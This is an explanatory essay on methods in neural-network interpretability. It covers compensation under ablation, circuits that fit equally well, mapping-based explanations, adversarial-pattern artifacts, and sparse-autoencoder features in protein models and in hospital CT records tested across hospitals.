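Ablation can also make an important part look unimportant. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues at DeepMind found that when they removed one attention layer from a language model, a later layer could compensate. They called this the hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. It occurred even in models trained without *dropout*, a technique that randomly switches off units during training. Dropout might have taught a model to cope with missing parts.

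Suppose one part normally adds 4 to the score for "Mary", while a backup adds nothing. If the first part is ablated, the backup adds 3, so the score falls by only 1, a quarter of what the first part normally contributes. Hu and colleagues cite later work in which the amount of compensation varied from input to input, so researchers can't correct for it with one fixed number.

An intervention can also make a part look more important than it is. Suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupted their singing at once, but birds recovered their song after permanent damage to the same region. Hu and colleagues explain that the sudden silencing also disturbed downstream circuits, so its effect did not reflect the region's own role alone.

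Neuroscientists can detect when one part of the brain backs up another by disabling both. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, activity in both halves of its brain predicts which movement it will make. When researchers briefly silenced a planning area in one half, the activity soon recovered. When they silenced the area in both halves, the activity didn't recover before the mouse had to move. The results suggest that each half can maintain the plan and help restore it in the other.

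With a neural network, a researcher can instead hold the backup at its usual value while she removes the first part. In the example above, the score then falls by the full 4. But first she has to find the backup, and there may be more than one.

### Two pathways, three circuits

Even perfectly measured effects may fit more than one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this with a network whose input *X* is either 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1, so either pathway alone is enough to produce the correct output.

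Researchers can test each possible circuit for faithfulness by setting everything outside it to zero. The first two columns of numbers show the results of this test, and the last two show what each circuit predicts if they also set one unit to 1.

| | *X* = 0 | *X* = 1 | *X* = 0, A forced to 1 | *X* = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
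| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three circuits pass the faithfulness test, so the test can't identify a single explanation. Choosing the simplest circuit makes things worse here, because it eliminates the circuit with both units, which is the only full description of the network. It also leaves a tie between A and B, which are interchangeable. Forcing each unit to 1 singles out the circuit with both units, since only that circuit predicts all four outputs.

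More interventions can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly. But in a large network, a second pathway may operate only on certain inputs, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions will reveal it.

In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues looked for this ambiguity in networks that they had trained on logical functions and that were small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and several interpretations of a single circuit. When they started from algorithms instead, they found that different algorithms could match one network, and that one algorithm could match different sets of activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that many incompatible circuits remained even when the circuits had to be accurate and as small as possible.

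### A mapping that does the work

Researchers with an algorithm in mind can look for a mapping between its variables and the network's activations. They use the mapping to swap a variable's value between two inputs, then count how often the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Most studies use linear mappings, such as the single directions in the dispute about GPT-2.

In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can match any algorithm if any kind of mapping is allowed. They also tested language models with random weights on the task with Mary and John. The models couldn't do the task, but with a flexible enough mapping they gave the predicted answer after 100 per cent of the swaps.

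Such a result is possible because a random network still responds differently to different sentences. Roughly, a flexible mapping can identify a sentence from its activations, compute the required name, and output new activations that happen to make the network produce that name. The mapping then contains the algorithm, and the network only converts the new activations into a name.

Allowing only linear mappings makes this much harder, but it assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, which researchers may not know. The restriction also doesn't fully prevent the problem, since Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction in a block with random weights. The score is more informative if researchers also report how well the same kind of mapping performs on random networks and on sentences it wasn't trained on.

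### Which part does what

Hu and colleagues distinguish *causal relevance* from *causal role*. A part is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the operation it performs, which may remain unclear even after an intervention changes the behaviour.

Suppose patching the "wheel" direction changes "boat" to "car". The direction might stand for wheels, for vehicles on land or for tarmac, and each would explain the change. To tell these apart, a researcher needs cases where each would lead to a different result. In a network that also recognizes bicycles and sledges, adding a wheel feature should raise the score for "bicycle" but not "sledge", while adding a land-vehicle feature might raise both. Hu and colleagues recommend first stating the proposed operation, then predicting where and when the effect should appear and what should stay the same.

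Finding the parts that matter most also doesn't show how they work together. Earlier researchers had identified two attention heads, which copy information from one word's position to another, as responsible for passing on the order of the names in layer 8 of GPT-2. Wu and colleagues searched for a direction in all the layer's heads together, leaving out one head at a time, and accuracy fell most when they left out either of those two. But a direction in one head alone switched no answers, and a direction in the two together switched fewer than 20 per cent, so the information seemed to be spread over most of the layer.

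### One true explanation or several useful ones?

Realists hold that a network carries out a particular computation, and that an explanation is correct if it describes that computation. The network with two pathways fits this view quite well, since it had a correct description that a better set of interventions revealed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't reject realism, but points out that realists need evidence that singles out one explanation.

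The paper itself takes the pragmatic view that the best explanation depends on what a researcher wants to do. Someone who wants a smaller copy of the two-pathway network can keep either A or B. But once researchers have fixed the questions, the kinds of explanation they will accept and the way they measure errors, the network determines which explanations do best. If several tie, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

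One objection is that researchers could choose questions that favour an explanation they already like. The paper concedes that its framework can't prevent this, and asks only that researchers report their choices so others can see the assumptions. It also warns that an explanation can do well on a practical benchmark without describing the network, so pragmatists need blank controls as much as realists do.

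The two views often lead to the same experiments. If a harmful behaviour has two sufficient pathways and an engineer removes only one, the behaviour will continue through the other. She therefore has a practical reason to look for the complete circuit, even if she does not care which description of the network is true.

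## When a feature is really in the network, what does it show about the world?

Suppose a researcher has found a feature, compared it with random networks and confirmed by intervention that the network relies on it. She has learned something about the network. But if she wants to learn about lungs or proteins, the network is part of her instrument, and a feature that is really in the network can still be an artifact.

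In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of the NIH ones. A program that ignored the lungs and sorted the X-rays by hospital would therefore have scored 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network could identify the hospital correctly more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The metal letters that technicians put at the edge of an X-ray to mark left and right apparently helped. A network trained on both sources to detect pneumonia scored 0.93 on new X-rays from them, but only about 0.82 on X-rays from a third source.

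A feature for the metal letter would pass many tests. A probe could find it, removing it could change the diagnosis, and a network with another seed would probably learn it too, because the same shortcut would lower its training error. Since the feature predicts pneumonia, someone could easily label it "pneumonia". Williams and colleagues describe the general philosophical problem as the search for what makes a representation stand for cats rather than cat-shaped things. With X-rays, a practical test is to copy the letter from one hospital's image onto another's and see whether the diagnosis changes.

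### Useful patterns that nobody can see

That test is possible because people can see the letter. Networks also respond to patterns that people can't see. In a famous example, researchers added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. The photograph looked the same to people, but a network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. Researchers call such inputs *adversarial examples*. At first, many thought these inputs fooled networks because the networks had memorized random noise in their training data.

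Andrew Ilyas and colleagues challenged this explanation in 2019. They took a picture of, say, a dog, changed it slightly until a network classified it as a cat, and labeled it "cat". They built a training set this way, so most of its labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained on these pictures could still recognize cats in ordinary photographs. The invisible patterns must have contained information about cats, and the researchers concluded that these patterns were real features of the data.

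In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) accepts that many of these patterns are not noise. He argues that they could still be artifacts, because an interaction between the data and a network's processing can produce a pattern that predicts well. For example, a viewer can infer from a lens flare in a photograph where the light source is and how bright it is, but the flare's shape and colour depend largely on the lens. When Buckner lived in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest on his cycling route gave him a visual migraine. This happened nowhere else in the country, so whenever he saw the migraine's jagged shimmer there, he could be sure he was in that forest, even though the shimmer was not a feature of the forest.

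His most exact comparison is the *Gibbs phenomenon*. Engineers often describe a signal as a sum of smooth waves. For a signal that jumps from −1 to 1 at *x* = 0, stays there for half a cycle and then drops back, the sum is

*f*(*x*) = (4 ÷ π) × (sin *x* + sin 3*x* ÷ 3 + sin 5*x* ÷ 5 + …)

A finite number of smooth waves can't make a vertical jump, so their sum rises too high before it settles. With three waves, the sum reaches 1.19 at 30 degrees after the jump. With 100 waves, it still reaches 1.18, but only 0.9 degrees after the jump. In general, the first peak of a sum of *n* waves comes 90 ÷ *n* degrees after the jump. The signal itself never goes above 1, so anyone unaware of this effect would report its maximum incorrectly. An engineer who knows the formula can ignore the peak's height and use its position to find the jump exactly.

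Buckner thinks the later layers of a network may produce useful artifacts of this kind. He points to the faint checkerboards in pictures from early image-generating networks, an artifact that engineers have already explained. These networks built a picture from overlapping patches. If each patch is three pixels wide and a new one starts every two pixels, every second pixel receives two patches and the rest receive one. Once engineers understood this, they could avoid the checkerboards by enlarging the picture first and filtering it afterwards.

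A pattern that people can't see isn't necessarily an artifact. Many birds have an extra kind of colour-detecting cell, so feathers that look dull to us may look vivid to a mate. Buckner asks how to tell whether a pattern that a network detects and we can't see is more like the feathers or the lens flare. He adds that the answer can depend on the purpose, as it did with the sparkles on the kidney sonogram. The director J.J. Abrams wanted lens flares in his *Star Trek* films, but a viewer who took one for a phaser beam would still be mistaken.

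### Features of the data and features of the world

The experiment with the mislabelled pictures is good evidence that the patterns are not noise. It is weaker evidence that they are features of cats, because the test and training photographs came from the same collection. A network that relied on metal letters would also do well on new X-rays from the same two hospitals. The letters are real features of the data, and so are traces left by a camera or by compression software.

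Ilyas and colleagues also argue from the fact that adversarial pictures made for one network often fool others into giving the same wrong answer. We would expect this if the networks had learned the same patterns from their data. But networks that process images in similar ways could also share an artifact, so their agreement doesn't settle whether the patterns are in the data.

Buckner shows that processing could create useful artifacts in a network that classifies pictures, but he doesn't trace any particular feature of such a network to this cause. The checkerboards appeared instead in pictures that networks generated. He also admits that the boundary he wants to draw is blurry, because the colours a bird sees in feathers depend on its eyes as well as on the feathers. A network can compute a feature only from its input, so when the feature predicts something about new inputs, it must be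 responding to some regularity in them, just as the migraine depended on flickering light that was really in the forest.

The two views are therefore largely compatible. Ilyas and colleagues are probably right that something in the data makes these patterns useful, and Buckner is right that they may be a poor guide to what that something is.

Buckner suggests three ways to make progress. Researchers can classify the patterns and find out which design choices produce each kind, as they did for the checkerboards. They can look for the same pattern with different methods, though he warns that they won't know which settings to vary until they understand the causes. They can also intervene on a pattern to see whether the thing they're studying changes. Migraine medicine might remove the shimmer, but it wouldn't change the forest. But if changing a pattern in a protein made the protein fold differently,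 the pattern would be unlikely to be a mere artifact. Buckner thinks requiring this test everywhere would be too strict, since some sciences can't intervene on what they study.

### Protein features without a label

Proteins are chains of amino acids, which biologists write as strings of letters, and a protein language model learns to fill in missing letters. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a small model of this kind. They compared the features with labels in Swiss-Prot, a database whose curators mark the known parts of proteins. In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a label, while no layer had more than 46 individual units that matched one.

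These numbers depend partly on the scoring. One feature was active at only two positions in a region hundreds of amino acids long. It was active in every such region in the test, but at only 1.1 per cent of the amino acids in those regions. Simon and Zou gave it full credit for each region. They scored the individual units in the same way, so the comparison is fair. They also shuffled ESM-2's weights as a blank control. This left hundreds of features for single amino acids but none that matched the biological labels, so the matches depended on what ESM-2 had learned.

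Fewer than a fifth of the features matched any label. The rest could be artifacts or discoveries, or the database could be incomplete. Gaps are common because identifying motifs (short functional patterns) by experiment is slow. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, one curated database contained only about 350 motifs in 2025.

Simon and Zou used a feature for the Nudix box, a motif in a family of enzymes, to find a likely gap in Swiss-Prot's labels. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated the feature had a Nudix label there. They looked up the exception in InterPro, which combines several other databases, and found a Nudix motif listed. This confirmed that the protein contained the motif, but not that the feature was active at the motif's location. They filled another gap the same way, for a family of enzymes that cut proteins.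 A third feature suggested where certain bacterial enzymes hold a sugar compound and a magnesium ion, but Simon and Zou left that for others to test.

InterPro's labels don't come from ESM-2, so they shouldn't repeat an error peculiar to the autoencoder. But InterPro's member databases mostly recognize a motif by comparing a protein's amino acid sequence with those of known relatives, and ESM-2 also learned from the sequences of related proteins. If a protein had kept the sequence of the Nudix box but lost the enzyme's activity, InterPro could still label the Nudix box and the feature could still activate on it. A biochemist could check by making the protein and measuring its activity, then replacing the one amino acid that the feature picks out and measuring again.

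An intervention on the network can't replace this experiment. Simon and Zou strengthened three features for a pattern in which glycine, the smallest amino acid, appears at every third position. ESM-2 then gave glycine a higher probability three positions further along, which shows that the features affect its predictions. The intervention doesn't show why such repeats are typical of collagen, the main protein in tendons. Biochemists know from X-ray studies that three chains of collagen wind around one another and that only glycine fits in the crowded centre.

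A laboratory measurement isn't automatically independent evidence either. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* describes features that track the measured temperature at which small antibody fragments lose their shape. Some correspond to known stabilizing bonds, and others point to amino acids that the researchers call "candidate" stabilizers. But the researchers had trained the network to predict heat stability, so the correlation with temperature is partly what they trained it to produce. Changing one of the candidate amino acids and heating the new fragment would be a better test.

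### Features tested at other hospitals

Researchers can use hospital records to check whether a feature predicts what later happens to patients. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of three networks, which processed abdominal CT scans, radiologists' written reports and laboratory results. They obtained 4,285 features from the records of 14,652 patients at Stanford's main hospital. They then tested whether each feature predicted any of 141 diagnoses that doctors first recorded one to four years after the scan.

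Holland and colleagues tested 604,185 pairs of a feature and a diagnosis. They used the Bonferroni correction to set the significance threshold at 0.05 ÷ 604,185, or about 1 in 12 million, and 4,463 pairs involving 397 features passed. They then applied the same features, without retraining, to patients who had played no part in the discovery. They counted a pair as replicated if the association went in the same direction and passed a looser threshold, meant to keep false positives to about 5 per cent of the replications.

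| New patients | Number | Pairs tested | Pairs replicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's main hospital | 3,667 | 4,463 | 3,095 (69.3%) |
| A community hospital outside Stanford | 17,224 | 4,463 | 3,314 (74.3%) |
| Four Mayo Clinic hospitals in another state | 6,085 | 3,109 | 1,701 (54.7%) |

More pairs replicated at the community hospital than at Stanford, probably because it had almost five times as many patients. The features from laboratory results were not tested at the Mayo Clinic, where fewer than a third of the patients had any results on record. One feature from the written reports, for cancer that has spread, predicted 32 diagnoses at Stanford. Of these, 26 replicated at the community hospital and none at the Mayo Clinic. Holland and colleagues say this is probably because the hospitals record diagnoses differently. If so, the failure to replicate is evidence about record-keeping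 more than about cancer.

Even a replicated association can mislead about causes. Cirrhosis, or scarring of the liver, can cause both fluid in the abdomen and liver cancer. Suppose 10 per cent of patients with cirrhosis and 0.1 per cent of other patients develop liver cancer, with or without the fluid. If 500 of 1,000 patients with cirrhosis have the fluid, but only 100 of 9,000 others do, about 8.4 per cent of patients with the fluid will develop the cancer, compared with 0.6 per cent of those without it. Patients with the fluid are then about 13 times as likely to develop the cancer, even though the fluid doesn't cause it.

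Holland and colleagues adjusted for age, smoking and other personal factors, and for up to ten other features that predicted the same diagnosis. At Stanford, 1,198 of the 4,463 associations remained, or 27 per cent. The feature for abdominal fluid lost 54 of its 68 associations. At the Mayo Clinic, 643 of the 3,109 associations remained. The adjustment can only account for measured causes, and the researchers say their results were sensitive to the rule for choosing which features to adjust for.

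The new patients and their doctors had no part in training the networks, so these tests are more independent than the comparison with InterPro. They are still not fully independent of the original analysis, because the features come from the same networks and autoencoders. The CT network's developers had also trained it partly on diagnosis codes, the same kind of record that Holland and colleagues used to define the later diseases.

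A diagnosis code records what a doctor looked for and wrote down. If doctors everywhere run more tests on patients with tubes and drains, they will find more diseases in those patients, and a feature for tubes will predict diagnoses at every hospital. Holland and colleagues suspect a similar effect with two features for abnormal heart recordings, because doctors may order heart recordings when they already suspect heart disease. They also concede that some of the "future" diseases may have been present but unrecorded at the time of the scan. They recommend following new patients and diagnosing them by criteria fixed in advance.

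### Two features nobody had named

Some of the features from CT scans didn't correspond to anything radiologists regularly wrote in their reports. One, numbered I76, predicted pneumonia and blood infections. When radiologists looked at scans that strongly activated it, they saw loops of bowel swollen with fluid. This is a good check because the radiologists could see the loops in the original scans without relying on the network. The check would have been better if they had looked at scans with high and low activations without knowing which were which.

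Another feature, I87, predicted 96 of the 141 diagnoses, more than any other. Of these associations, 93 replicated at the community hospital, 73 replicated at the Mayo Clinic, and 52 remained after the adjustment. I87 is more common in people who have had their gallbladder removed, but this doesn't seem to explain its predictions. Holland and colleagues covered small parts of 15 patients' scans and found that the feature depended most on the liver, the spleen, the first part of the small intestine and the veins nearby. They think the network may have learned to detect a condition that medicine hasn't recognized.

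I87 could be a real condition that people have overlooked, like the bird's feathers. It could also be like a lens flare, something the network produces when several ordinary signs of illness occur together. Replication across hospitals makes noise very unlikely, but it can't distinguish between these two explanations, because every hospital's scans went through the same network.

For some purposes the difference may not matter. Holland and colleagues added ten features for each of 21 diseases to a model that already used markers from the medical literature. The model's average score for new patients rose from 0.749 to 0.774, with no significant gain for dementia. A doctor can use such a feature to decide which patients to watch without knowing what it is, just as an engineer can use the false peak to find a jump. The doctor would need to know more to treat the cause of the disease.

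### From the model to the domain

Hu and colleagues hold that a mechanism found in a model is primarily a source of hypotheses about the domain, because a network can predict data well using a computation quite unlike the process that produced the data. Only evidence from outside the model can show whether the computation corresponds to that process. They cite the work on proteins as an example of using a model to learn about something outside it.

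This seems right, but one feature can support several claims, some with better evidence than others. The finding that patients with high I87 activations later receive more diagnoses is already more than a hypothesis, because it held at hospitals in another state. It is still a guess that I87 corresponds to a single condition of the body, and a further guess that this condition causes any of the diseases.

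Mariner 4 tested the canals by taking a camera to Mars. For I87, a first step could be to examine the liver, spleen and nearby veins with ultrasound in patients with high and low activations. Ultrasound uses sound instead of X-rays, so it would not share the CT scanner's errors. The examiner should not know which patients had high activations and which had low ones.
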